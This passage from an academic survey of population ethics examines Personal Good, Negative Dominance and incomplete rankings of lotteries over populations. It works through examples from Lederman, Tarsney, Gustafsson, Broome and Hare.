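| Opposite fates | Ann 1.1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1.1 |

Opposite fates is better by Personal Good, because it gives each person a better prospect. But it is certain to leave one person worse off than the other, while shared fate is certain to leave them equal. Gustafsson and colleagues trace this kind of example to Roger Myerson, and cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey among those who argue that society may prefer the equal outcomes. Choosing a concave f wouldn't satisfy these egalitarians. If we change 1.1 to 1, the two lotteries have the same value for every f, because f applies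 to each life separately. In a 2017 preprint of their paper, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas describe indifference to equality, both in prospects and in final outcomes, as characteristic of Harsanyi's kind of utilitarianism.

Lederman and colleagues reply that an additive ranking doesn't depend on Personal Good. Gustafsson and colleagues derive an additive ranking from the weaker principle of correlated stochastic dominance, which on its own allows a preference for shared fate.

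The weaker principle offers egalitarians little once we combine it with expected multi-utility. Suppose Ann exists only on heads, at welfare 1, while Bob exists for certain and has 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The weaker principle allows us to swap Bob's results, because he is the only person certain to exist and Ann is unaffected. It follows that raising Bob from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to φ when Ann lives at 1 as when she doesn't exist. The same argument works if Ann lives at 0. So raising Bob from 0 to 1 adds the same amount whether Ann is at 1 or at 0, and

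φ(Ann 1, Bob 1) + φ(Ann 0, Bob 0) = φ(Ann 1, Bob 0) + φ(Ann 0, Bob 1).

Every function therefore assigns the same expected utility to shared and opposite fates when the good result is 1 in both lotteries. Egalitarians have to reject either expected multi-utility or the weaker principle. They have some reason to reject the principle, since they may want Bob to get his good result when Ann exists at 1, so that the two are equal. The reply shows that egalitarians disagree with more than Personal Good, but not that they are wrong to care about equality in the final outcome.

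### Can a lottery be good for someone?

Tarsney and colleagues mention another doubt about Personal Good. People benefit from how their lives go, and someone whose life turns out badly gains nothing from having had a good chance. If so, it isn't obvious that a lottery can be good for anyone, and improving everyone's prospects may not be a reason to call a lottery better. Pareto for outcomes avoids this doubt because it compares only lives that people actually live.

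Personal Good also gives results that are hard to accept in some cases with no limit on population size. Tarsney and colleagues adapt one such case from the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose there are infinitely many states of the world. One person exists in the first, three in the second, seven in the third, and so on, because each state includes everyone from the state before plus a new group that outnumbers them by one. In one lottery, the new group in whichever state occurs lives at −1 and everyone else who exists lives at 1. In the other lottery, the two welfare levels are swapped.

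With suitable probabilities, each possible person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life in the first lottery and only a one-third chance in the second. Personal Good therefore implies that the first lottery is better. But in every state, total welfare is −1 in the first lottery and 1 in the second. A total utilitarian who accepts Personal Good would have to choose a lottery that is certain to turn out worse.

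Proposition 1 covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where the conflict can't arise. The rankings in the theorem satisfy Personal Good, and if every outcome of one such lottery is better than every outcome of another, the first also has a higher expected value. Still, the infinite case suggests that Personal Good has exceptions, and Tarsney and colleagues accept that this may weaken its appeal in finite cases.

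### Identifying people across outcomes

Personal Good also assumes that the same person could exist in different outcomes. The comparison of J and K makes sense only if the Ann who might exist on heads could be the same person as the Ann who might exist on tails. Some philosophers deny that people have identities across possible worlds. Lederman and colleagues accept that, if these philosophers are right, Personal Good is either incoherent or never applies, but they point out that the same is true of every related principle about prospects. Gustafsson and colleagues add that nearly all work in the tradition of Harsanyi and of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson makes the same assumption.

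The formula doesn't depend on this shared assumption, which could still be false. T and N depend only on the expected number of people at each welfare level, so we could replace the part of Personal Good about equal prospects with the impersonal principle that two lotteries are equally good if they have the same expected number of people at every welfare level. J and K satisfy this condition, since both offer an even chance of a life at each of the welfare levels 10, 2 and 4. The other reshuffled lotteries in the proof satisfy it too, so the argument for adding up lives would still work.

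The impersonal principle, however, needs a different defence. Personal Good is attractive because it makes the comparison depend on what each individual stands to gain or lose. Without individuals who persist across outcomes, no one's equal prospects could explain why J and K are equally good. An average utilitarian would have little reason to accept the impersonal principle.

A more radical objection to any argument of this type is that the ranking of outcomes may be more fundamental than the ranking of lotteries, so that we can't learn about the first from principles about the second. Lederman and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that two sets are the same size exactly when their members can be paired off, and that every set is larger than any of its proper subsets. Together these imply that there are no infinite sets, but it would be odd to draw that conclusion, because the question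 of which sets exist seems prior to the question of how to compare their sizes. Someone who takes the same attitude to populations could keep average utilitarianism as a ranking of outcomes and reject one of the principles about lotteries. They would then need another way to compare policies with uncertain results. If they used expected averages, they would rank K above J, although nobody's prospects differ between the two.

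## Whether a lottery can be better when none of its outcomes is

Proposition 1 allows gaps between populations of different sizes if the gaps come from different critical levels. A ranking with such gaps still compares many lotteries whose outcomes it can't compare, so one lottery can be better than another even though no outcome of the first is better than any outcome of the second. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proposed a principle that forbids this. Lederman and colleagues then proved that adding the principle to their theorem's assumptions rules out all gaps.

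In their 2024 version, *Negative Dominance* holds that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is at least as good as some outcome of the second. The 2023 version requires the first outcome to be strictly better. The two versions can differ when the lotteries share an outcome. A shared outcome is as good as itself, so it satisfies the 2024 condition, but the 2023 version still requires a strictly better outcome. The 2024 version is therefore the weaker assumption, and it is enough to prove the theorem.

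### The case for Negative Dominance

The principle is hardly controversial for complete rankings. If no outcome of p is at least as good as any outcome of q, completeness implies that every outcome of q is better than every outcome of p, so nobody would call p the better lottery. This argument fails if the ranking is incomplete, because the outcomes may be incomparable. Lederman thinks the principle is no less plausible for incomplete rankings, because it has the same form as the usual dominance principles.

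Lederman describes a consumer offered a gamble with even odds of (4, −2) and (−2, 4), where the numbers are changes in the amounts of two goods. If the consumer prefers neither result to doing nothing, Negative Dominance implies that they shouldn't prefer the gamble either, even though it looks better than doing nothing because it adds one unit of each good on average.

Lederman and colleagues add that it is hard to explain why such a lottery would be better. One can't say that the lottery might turn out better than the alternative, or that it gives a higher chance of an outcome at least as good as some threshold.

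Tarsney and colleagues argue that lottery p cannot be better than lottery q if no possible outcome of p is better than any possible outcome of q. Suppose you know all the chances, and your preferences match the truth about which outcomes are better. You then prefer no possible outcome of p to any possible outcome of q, so, they argue, you can have no reason for choosing p that defeats your reasons for choosing q. This means you are not required to choose p, but you would be if p were better. The weak step is the claim about reasons, because it assumes that every reason to choose a lottery comes from comparing its outcomes with the alternative's. If p improves some people's prospects, that may also be a reason to choose it.

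Lederman proved that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance, unlike the stronger principles that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, and later Caspar Hare, had formulated. Those principles match up the outcomes of two lotteries one by one, whereas Negative Dominance compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other. Hare's puzzle in the next section illustrates how the stronger principles conflict with stochastic dominance. Avoiding this conflict is an advantage because many people would be reluctant to give up stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend specifically for incomplete preferences in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

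### A conflict within the critical band

Let f(u) = u, let the band run from 0 to 8, and consider two lotteries that depend on a fair coin toss.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| p | Ann 5, Bob 5.5, Carl 5.5 | Ann 5 |
| q | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Carl 5 |

Ann lives at 5 whatever happens. Bob and Carl each have a 50% chance of existing under both lotteries, but they live at 5.5 under p and at 5 under q. By Personal Good, p is therefore better, since p improves Bob's and Carl's prospects and leaves Ann's unchanged.

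| | Value at c | c = 0 | c = 5.5 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p on heads | 16 − 3c | 16 | −0.5 | −8 |
| p on tails | 5 − c | 5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| q, heads or tails | 10 − 2c | 10 | −1 | −6 |
| Expected value of p | 10.5 − 2c | 10.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Expected value of q | 10 − 2c | 10 | −1 | −6 |

The expected value of p is half a unit higher than that of q at every critical level c, so p is better than q. But the outcome of p with three people has a higher value than either pair in q only when c is below 6, and the outcome with Ann alone has a higher value than either pair only when c is above 5. Each outcome of p is therefore incomparable with each outcome of q, and Negative Dominance implies that p is not better than q.

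A defender of the band can't avoid the conflict by rejecting Personal Good, because the band's own formula ranks p higher. They have to reject Negative Dominance or change the formula for lotteries.

Narrowing the band doesn't help either. If it runs only from 5 to 5.1, we can put Ann at 5.02 in both lotteries, and Bob and Carl at 5.03 under p and 5.02 under q. Then p leads by 0.01 at every critical level, and its outcomes are still incomparable with those of q.

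Sets of utility functions can violate Negative Dominance without using critical levels. Lederman and colleagues give an example that uses total and average welfare:

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 people at 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 people at 5 | 10 | 5 |

The population of ten is incomparable with the other two. But a lottery with an even chance of the largest or the smallest population has an expected total of 30 and an expected average of 3, both higher than those of the population of ten. Personal Good excludes average welfare from the set, so Proposition 1 rules out this example, but not the one with Ann, Bob and Carl.

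### Proposition 2

According to Proposition 2, the following statements are equivalent:

- The ranking has an expected multi-utility representation and satisfies Personal Good, Pareto, Continuity, Anonymity and Negative Dominance.
- The ranking is expected critical-level generalised utilitarianism, which is the formula in Proposition 1 with S reduced to a single critical level c.

The ranking is therefore complete. Proposition 1 had to assume completeness for fixed populations, but here Negative Dominance and the other conditions imply it.

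To see why, suppose the set contained both the sum of welfare and the sum of the square roots of welfare. Then, for two people, welfare levels of 5 and 5 are incomparable with levels of 12 and 0. Now take two pairs of people, Ann with Bob and Carl with Dina.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Ann 5, Bob 5, Carl 12, Dina 0 | Ann 12, Bob 0, Carl 5, Dina 5 |
| Matched | Ann 5.1, Bob 5, Carl 5, Dina 5 | Ann 12, Bob 0, Carl 12, Dina 0 |

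Everyone has the same prospects in both lotteries except Ann, who does slightly better in the matched one, so Personal Good favours it. But neither of its outcomes is at least as good as an outcome of the split lottery:

| Outcome | Sum of welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Split, heads or tails | 22 | 7.94 |
| Matched, heads | 20.1 | 8.97 |
| Matched, tails | 24 | 6.93 |

Negative Dominance therefore implies that the matched lottery is not better, which contradicts Personal Good.

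The general proof has the same structure. Suppose two outcomes with the same people are incomparable. Continuity ensures that they remain incomparable after a small enough improvement to one of them. Existence Independence, which follows from Personal Good and expected multi-utility, lets us add a second group to both outcomes without changing the comparison. Anonymity makes it irrelevant which group has which distribution of welfare. We can then build a split lottery and a matched lottery and derive the contradiction. Outcomes with the same people are therefore always comparable, and Proposition 1 applies. Gaps could then come only from disagreement about the critical level, and an example like the one with Ann, Bob and Carl rules that out.

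This last step in the proof by Lederman and colleagues requires welfare levels whose values on the scale of f lie between two critical levels. If f is bounded, there may be none, because all the critical levels could lie above any value that f can reach. The theorem still holds, because a split lottery and a matched lottery can be built from any two incomparable populations. But the single remaining critical level might also lie above any value that f can reach, in which case adding anyone, however happy, would make the world worse. Lederman and colleagues suggest an extra axiom to exclude this.

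Proposition 2 doesn't determine c, so someone who accepts the proposition must again choose between the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, both of which the band from 0 to 8 avoided.

### Artists and bankers

Proposition 2 assumes expected multi-utility. Tarsney and colleagues give a more general argument that does not make this assumption and applies to gaps between individual lives as well as between populations. Their March 2024 version sets out the argument in full. The abstract of the April 2025 revision, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, describes the target as "many forms of moral and prudential value incompleteness".

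The argument begins with Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Art would give her creative freedom, and banking would give her financial stability and regular travel. Neither life seems better for her, and an extra $1,000 in salary would not change that. Now suppose a choice affects two people, and a fair coin toss decides which lives they lead.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
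| Split | First an artist, second a banker | First a banker, second an artist |
| Matched | First a slightly better-off artist, second an artist | Both bankers |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of either career. The matched lottery gives the first person a slightly better version of the artist's life, so it is better by Personal Good. But if its outcomes are incomparable with those of the split lottery, Negative Dominance implies that it is not better.

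To show that the outcomes are incomparable, Tarsney and colleagues use two auxiliary premises. *Incomparability Transmission* holds that if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and that person's two possible lives are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable. Two artists are therefore incomparable with an artist and a banker, and so are two bankers. *Small Improvements* holds that if an outcome is incomparable with two others, then we can make one person in it slightly better or worse off without making it comparable with either. This allows us to improve the first artist's life. (If only a slight worsening is possible, a similar argument works.)

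An egalitarian might object that two artists are better than an artist and a banker because they are more equal. Tarsney and colleagues reply that we can improve a life in the split lottery instead. Personal Good then implies that the split lottery is better. Its outcomes are less equal, so the egalitarian has no reason to call them better.

Another objection is that two artists, one of them slightly better off, are better than an artist and a banker, because the first person gains and the second does not lose. This seems reasonable, but Tarsney and colleagues warn that the rule behind it produces cycles. Here is one:

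| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artist with higher pay | Artist |
| 2 | Artist | Banker |
| 3 | Banker | Banker with lower pay |
| 4 | Banker with lower pay | Artist with higher pay |

Suppose these small differences in pay never make an artist's life comparable with a banker's. Each outcome is then better than the next for one person and incomparable with it for the other, and outcome 4 is related to outcome 1 in the same way. The rule would therefore rank the outcomes in a cycle, with each better than the next and outcome 4 better than outcome 1. So an outcome has to be at least as good for everyone, not just worse for nobody, before we can call it better on these grounds.

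### From single lives to whole populations

If we replace the banker's life with non-existence, the argument applies to any view on which adding a person with a certain kind of life always leaves the old and new populations incomparable.

It also works for whole groups. Tarsney and colleagues call two distributions of lives *strongly incomparable* if switching a group from one to the other makes the outcomes incomparable no matter who else exists. Policies A (100 people at 20) and B (150 people at 15) are strongly incomparable under the band from 0 to 8. Suppose two countries each face these policies, and A+ is the same as A except that the 100 people are at 20.1.

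| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A in one country, B in the other: 4,250 − 250c | The reverse: 4,250 − 250c |
| Matched | A+ in one country, A in the other: 4,010 − 200c | B in both: 4,500 − 300c |

The matched lottery's expected value is 5 higher at every critical level c. But two countries with B have a higher value than one country with each policy only when c is below 5, and two countries with versions of A have a higher value than one with each only when c is above 4.8. So no outcome of one lottery is comparable with any outcome of the other.

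A view that rejects Existence Independence could deny that any distributions are strongly incomparable, since how A and B compare in one country might depend on conditions in the other. Tarsney and colleagues reply that their argument needs only one set of distributions that fits the pattern, and that they know of no plausible theory with gaps that lacks such a set. Their premises do not include Independence, so someone who gives it up to keep both gaps and Negative Dominance must still reject Personal Good or deny that any distributions fit the pattern.

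The argument also extends to infinite populations. Tarsney and colleagues cite results by William Zame and Luc Lauwers showing that, on fairly weak assumptions, a complete ranking of infinite outcomes has no finite description, so no finite agent could represent it, let alone know it. The infinite case that they adapt from Kowalczyk casts doubt on Negative Dominance as well as Personal Good. For a total utilitarian, the two principles conflict in this case even though the ranking of outcomes is complete, so at least one of them has exceptions.

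### If it is indeterminate which ranking is right

Tarsney and colleagues think that someone committed to gaps would most naturally reject Negative Dominance. Such a person could reject Personal Good instead, as they report Ralf Bader would, but the familiar reasons for rejecting it have no obvious connection with gaps. Some theories already violate Negative Dominance, including Gustafsson's view that lives within a critical range are undistinguished, because his rule for lotteries satisfies Personal Good.

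The response works best if a gap means that it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct. Broome's view is of this kind, since he holds that there is a single critical level but that it is vague what that level is. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carl, the heads outcome of p is better than either outcome of q if the critical level c is below 6, and the tails outcome of p is better than either if c is above 5. So p has an outcome better than both outcomes of q wherever the critical level lies, although which outcome that is depends on the level.

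Tarsney and colleagues propose *Supervaluational Negative Dominance* to fit this reading. It allows one lottery to be better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The pair of outcomes can vary between completions, whereas the original Negative Dominance requires the same pair to be ranked this way on every completion. They suggest that the new principle may explain why the original seemed plausible, and conjecture that it is compatible with gaps in finite cases.

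If we treat each function in the set as one admissible completion, expected multi-utility implies a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, with "at least as good as" replacing "better than" in the condition on outcomes. If p is better than q, then p's expected value is at least as high as q's under every function. A lottery's expected value lies between the values of its worst and best outcomes, so under each function the best outcome of p is at least as good as the worst outcome of q.

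Broome can accept Negative Dominance as a claim about which lotteries are better. Every candidate critical level gives a complete ranking that satisfies the principle. So it is determinate that the correct ranking is complete and satisfies Negative Dominance, even though it is indeterminate which ranking is correct. The principle fails only if we read "better" as "determinately better". Proposition 2 therefore proves something Broome already believes.

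This defence depends on a supervaluational theory of vagueness, on which a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its terms precise. "The heads outcome of p is better than q's outcomes, or the tails outcome is" passes this test. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles 2007) surveys formal treatments of failed comparisons and contrasts supervaluation with fuzzy set theory. A fuzzy theory uses degrees of truth, and in its standard form an "or" statement is only as true as the truer of its parts. If the degree of truth is the share of the band that supports a claim, the first part is true to degree 0.75 and the second to degree 0.375, so the whole statement is true only to degree 0.75. A defender of the fuzzy theory would need a different explanation of why p is definitely better.

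### If the gap is incommensurability or parity

Someone who holds that A and B are incommensurable, or on a par in Chang's sense, thinks that no complete ranking is a candidate for the truth, even if we make "better" more precise. On this view, the functions in the set only represent the gaps in the ranking, so the fact that they all rank p higher describes the verdict that p is better but doesn't explain why it is.

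Rabinowicz defines two outcomes as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one, which comes closer to the supervaluational defence. If each permissible set of preferences corresponds to a critical level in the band, anyone with permissible preferences must prefer p to q, though they may differ about which of p's outcomes they prefer to q's. Rabinowicz could then reject Negative Dominance without treating the gap as vagueness. But he would have to explain why people may choose any critical level in the band yet must compare lotteries by expected value once they have chosen one.

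Another possible explanation is based on expected population size. The outcomes are incomparable because they contain different numbers of people, and there is no fact about exactly how much numbers count. But both lotteries have an expected population of two, so a planner can compare them without deciding how much numbers count. The same reasoning supports Lederman's gamble, because someone who gains one unit of each good on average doesn't need an exchange rate between the goods. Defenders of Negative Dominance can reply that nobody receives the average. If heads leaves Ann with two companions and tails leaves her with none, a planner needs a reason to treat the extra person after heads as making up for the missing person after tails.

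The disagreement is easier to locate if Bob and Carl are at 5 in p as well. The lotteries are then "one or three" and "always two" from the previous section, which are equally good even though no outcome of one is comparable with any outcome of the other. Negative Dominance permits this tie because it restricts only when one lottery is better than another. But raising Bob and Carl to 5.5 on heads must then make p better. Anyone who accepts the tie already accepts that two lotteries can be comparable when none of their outcomes are, and it is hard to see why they should then deny that one such lottery can be slightly better than the other.

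Tarsney and colleagues also describe an individualist justification for the tie and for the lead. On this view, how well things go for each person is what matters fundamentally, and the overall value of an outcome is only a summary. For example, an outcome in which two people have 2 and 0 is better than one in which they have 0 and 1. That verdict summarises three facts: the first outcome is better for one person, it is worse for the other, and the gain is larger than the loss. A principle based only on the overall value of outcomes can leave out something that matters, such as the better prospects of Bob and Carl. This justification works whether the gap is vagueness, incommensurability or parity, but it depends on the contested idea that a lottery can be good for someone.

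Rejecting Negative Dominance raises a further problem for some defenders of gaps. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody and others have based theories of choice on the stronger principle that compares options state by state. If Negative Dominance is false, that principle is false too, so these philosophers can't escape the argument this way.

### Can lotteries teach us how outcomes rank?

The objection that outcomes are more fundamental than lotteries applies to this argument too. It would be odd if principles about social lotteries settled whether an artist's life is better for Patricia than a banker's. Tarsney and colleagues see this as a reason to consider keeping the gaps despite their argument. For populations, Lederman and colleagues conclude that if there are independent grounds for thinking some outcomes are incomparable, at least one of the principles about lotteries must be false, even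 if we can't tell which.

But less basic facts can still be evidence about more basic ones. The temperature of a room explains the reading on a thermometer, and we learn the temperature from the reading. Similarly, the ranking of outcomes might explain the ranking of lotteries even if some judgements about lotteries are easier to make. It may be easier to judge that Bob and Carl's better prospects make p better than q than to judge whether one person at 5 is incomparable with two.

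How much the argument proves therefore depends on the strength of the independent grounds for gaps. The small-improvement argument provides some evidence, but people could also be reluctant to rank two options because they don't know which is better. Personal Good and Negative Dominance both seem plausible, and each has possible exceptions. A person could reasonably be more confident that Patricia's two lives are incomparable than that both principles are true without exception. They would still have to decide between p and q. Personal Good implies that p is better, while Negative Dominance implies that it is not, even though nobody's prospects are better under q.

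## Keeping incompleteness by giving up the independence axiom

Any ranking that follows a set of utility functions satisfies Independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes how they rank. Someone who accepts both gaps and Negative Dominance can therefore respond to the conflict between them by rejecting Independence. Lederman explores this option in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, mainly for one person's preferences over goods, but his theory can also be tested on populations.

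### Apples and oranges

Lederman's gamble from the previous section is a fair coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). Suppose the two goods are apples and oranges, so that (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer wants more of each fruit, but both trades are incomparable with keeping what she has (0, 0).

If she values each fruit linearly and is neutral about risk, it seems that the toss should be as good for her as its average, (1, 1). She prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the toss would also be better than (0, 0), which Negative Dominance rules out.

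One reason to favor Negative Dominance is that the average doesn't show which gains and losses occur together. A toss that gives (4, 4) on heads and (−2, −2) on tails also averages (1, 1), but is a much easier choice. The consumer is sure that she wants its good result and doesn't want its bad one. With the first toss, she is certain to end up with a trade she doesn't prefer to what she has.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, adds an argument about menus. Suppose she can keep what she has or make either trade, and rationality permits all three options. Someone then replaces the two trades with a coin toss between them. It would be bizarre if rationality now required her to accept the toss, since she has no special liking for coin tosses.

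### Why Independence is in trouble

One could simply reject the rule that a lottery is as good as its average. But Lederman's main result, Proposition 2.2, reaches the same conflict from a much weaker rule. It says that these five premises are inconsistent:

- *Pareto*: having at least as much of both fruits is at least as good, and having more of one as well is better.
- *Converse Pareto*: one result is at least as good as another only if it contains at least as much of both fruits.
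- *Unidimensional Expectations*: if the results of a lottery differ in only one fruit, the lottery is exactly as good as its average.
- *Independence*.
- *Negative Dominance*.

Unidimensional Expectations doesn't apply to the coin toss between the two trades, because the results differ in both fruits. The principle is close to true by definition for a risk-neutral person who values each fruit linearly. The proof combines it with Independence in three steps. All the results in each row are equally likely.

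| Step | Possible results | Compared with (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | equally good |
| 2 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | better |
| 3 | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | better |

Winning or losing four apples on a coin toss is as good as getting nothing, and so is winning or losing four oranges. By Independence, an even chance of either gamble is also as good as getting nothing, which gives step 1. Step 2 adds four oranges to one of the losing results and four apples to the other, so it is better than step 1. Step 3 groups the results of step 2 into pairs. The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, and an even chance of each is as good as (4, −2). The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in apples, and an even chance of each is as good as (−2, 4). By Independence again, the lottery in step 3 is as good as the one in step 2. It is therefore better than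 (0, 0), although neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is.

Converse Pareto is implausible taken literally, because it means that the consumer wouldn't give up one orange for a hundred apples. But the proof uses it only to show that the two trades in step 3 are incomparable with (0, 0). Even if she would accept any trade that gave her at least ten of one fruit for each of the other, the two trades in step 3 would still be incomparable with (0, 0) and the contradiction would remain. Lederman also proves a version of the result that allows for risk aversion and diminishing interest in extra fruit, so neither removes the contradiction.

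We can keep Independence, Negative Dominance and gaps by giving up Unidimensional Expectations. Suppose the set of utility functions contains every function that never falls when the amount of either fruit rises. One lottery is then better than another only if it stochastically dominates the other, and Negative Dominance holds. But on this ranking, an even chance of a hundred apples or none isn't better than one apple for certain.

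### A ranking without Independence

Lederman's alternative treats a lottery differently if every two of its possible results are comparable. Call such a lottery *gap-free* (Lederman's word is "good"). The toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is gap-free, but the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is not. Under his axiom *Good Expectations*, a gap-free lottery is exactly as good as its average. He shows in Proposition 3.1 that this axiom is consistent with Pareto, Converse Pareto, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance.

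The usual definition of stochastic dominance doesn't work when some results are incomparable. Suppose one lottery gives a 70% chance of (2, 2) and a 30% chance of (0, 0), and another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first has a 70% chance of a result at least as good as (2, 0), while the second has only a two-in-three chance. The same is true for (0, 2), and the first also has a higher chance of (2, 2). The first therefore dominates by the usual definition, even though it has a 30% chance of (0, 0), which is worse than anything in the second. Following the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, Lederman uses a stricter test. One lottery dominates another only if we can split both into slices of equal probability and pair them so that each slice of the first is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better.

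The ranking in his proof contains only the comparisons that these axioms require, but it still ranks the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) above some certain outcomes. If we replace (−2, 4) with (−2, −2), the toss gets worse and becomes gap-free, with an average of (1, −2). The original toss is therefore better than getting (1, −2) for certain. By the same reasoning, it is also better than (−2, 1). It is incomparable with (0, 0) and with its own average, (1, 1).

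A weaker form of Independence, which Lederman calls *Comparable Independence*, still holds. Mixing two lotteries with a third leaves their ranking unchanged as long as every possible result of the three lotteries is comparable with every other.

By contrast, Lederman proves that if the set of utility functions in expected multi-utility satisfies Pareto, Converse Pareto and Unidimensional Expectations, then every lottery is as good as its average, whether or not it is gap-free. Expected multi-utility agrees with the ranking in his proof about gap-free lotteries, and it makes every comparison that ranking makes. The two differ only where expected multi-utility ranks a pair of lotteries that Lederman's ranking leaves incomparable.

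### Take the sugar

Lederman could have used a stronger principle than Negative Dominance, one that compares lotteries state by state. A puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare's 2010 paper "Take the Sugar" shows a drawback of doing so. Let A be (3, 1) and B be (1, 3), and let A+ and B+ be sweetened versions with one more of each fruit. Each sweetened prize is better than its plain version but incomparable with the other plain prize.

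| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (3, 1) | B (1, 3) |
| Sweetened | A+ (4, 2) | B+ (2, 4) |
| Sweetened and flipped | B+ (2, 4) | A+ (4, 2) |

Hare asks whether you must choose the flipped gamble over the plain one. Philosophers call this problem *opaque sweetening*, because you know that the flipped gamble contains extra fruit but can't say that you will prefer what you get.

Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz think you must choose the flipped gamble. The sweetened gamble is better than the plain one however the coin lands. The flipped gamble offers the same chances of the same prizes as the sweetened one, and it shouldn't matter which side of the coin brings which prize. Stochastic dominance also implies that you must choose the flipped gamble.

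Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody, and Adam Bales with Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield think that you may choose either gamble. The flipped gamble gives you B+ instead of A if the coin lands heads, and A+ instead of B if it lands tails. You don't prefer B+ to A or A+ to B. You therefore know that someone who shared your preferences and could see the coin would not prefer the flipped gamble, so these philosophers see nothing wrong with deferring to that person now. The general principle is *Statewise Negative Dominance*: if the first gamble's prize isn't better than the second's in any state, the first gamble isn't better than the second.

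Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti noticed a similar conflict in 2008. Under their *Vagueness Sure Thing* principle, if f₁ is incomparable with g₁ and f₂ is incomparable with g₂, then mixing f₁ with f₂ and g₁ with g₂ in the same proportion produces incomparable lotteries. B+ is incomparable with A, and A+ with B, so the principle implies that the flipped and plain gambles are incomparable, but stochastic dominance implies that the flipped gamble is better.

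Negative Dominance doesn't have this implication. It applies only if no prize of one gamble is better than any prize of the other, and here A+ is better than A, even though they come up on different sides of the coin. The toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is a different problem, because neither result is better than (0, 0), whichever side of the coin it comes up on.

Francis and Gustafsson question the appeal to a better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know you won't be indifferent between them once you see how the coin lands, but you should be indifferent now. So it isn't always right to adopt an attitude you know you would have with full information.

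Lederman's more damaging objection is that the statewise principle conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations about gambles over a single fruit. Suppose one gamble loses four apples on heads and wins four on tails, and another loses two oranges on heads and wins four on tails. The first averages nothing and the second averages one orange, so by Unidimensional Expectations the second is better. But choosing the second over the first means four more apples and two fewer oranges on heads, and four fewer apples and four more oranges on tails. The consumer plausibly wouldn't prefer either change, in which case the statewise principle implies that the second gamble isn't better. Hare developed a theory of this type, deferentialism, but eventually rejected it. It lets someone refuse a coin toss that wins a hundred apples or loses one, because they may value apples very little in the state where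 they win and a great deal in the state where they lose.

Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument for the flipped gamble. Suppose C is worse than both A and B in every way. It is hard to deny that you should be indifferent about which side of a coin brings A and which brings C, and the same holds for B and C. Now suppose three equally likely states have prizes A, B and C in that order. Swapping A with C gives C, B, A. Swapping C with B then gives B, C, A, and swapping C with A gives B, A, C. You should be indifferent to each swap, so you should be indifferent between the first arrangement and the last, which differ only in the positions of A and B. The argument ignores the state that each swap leaves unchanged, which requires the Sure-Thing Principle, the counterpart of Independence for gambles described state by state. Someone who gives up Independence can't rely on this argument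 and has to defend stochastic dominance directly, on the grounds that only the chances of the prizes matter.

### Populations and Personal Good

Lederman's theory fits the critical band closely. Let f(u) = u and let the band run from 0 to 8, and describe each population by two numbers, its value at c = 0 and its value at c = 8. Policy A is (2,000, 1,200), B is (2,250, 1,050) and C is (1,800, 600). One population is at least as good as another exactly when both of its numbers are at least as high. Pareto and Converse Pareto say the same about apples and oranges. (Some pairs of numbers don't describe a population, because the number of people must be whole, but we can still compare gap-free lotteries by their averages.)

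This theory satisfies Personal Good in some cases, including whenever the number of people is certain. The band ranks any two populations of the same size, so every lottery is then gap-free and the theory compares expected total welfare. More generally, Personal Good holds between any two gap-free lotteries. If each person is equally likely to exist under both, the expected number of people is the same, and better prospects raise both averages.

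It fails for lotteries that aren't gap-free, such as "one or three", which Personal Good implies is exactly as good as "always two". Suppose everyone who exists lives at 5. Then "one or three" results in (15, −9) if Bob and Carl both join Ann and (5, −3) if neither does, and these two outcomes are incomparable. "Always two" always results in (10, −6).

The theory also has to rule out this tie. If Bob and Carl are each raised to 5.5 in "one or three", the outcome with three people becomes (16, −8), and the new lottery stochastically dominates the old one. If the old lottery were as good as "always two", the new one would be better than "always two" by transitivity. But neither of the new lottery's outcomes is at least as good as (10, −6), so this would violate Negative Dominance. Keeping stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance therefore means rejecting both halves of Personal Good, the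 one about equal prospects and the one about better prospects.

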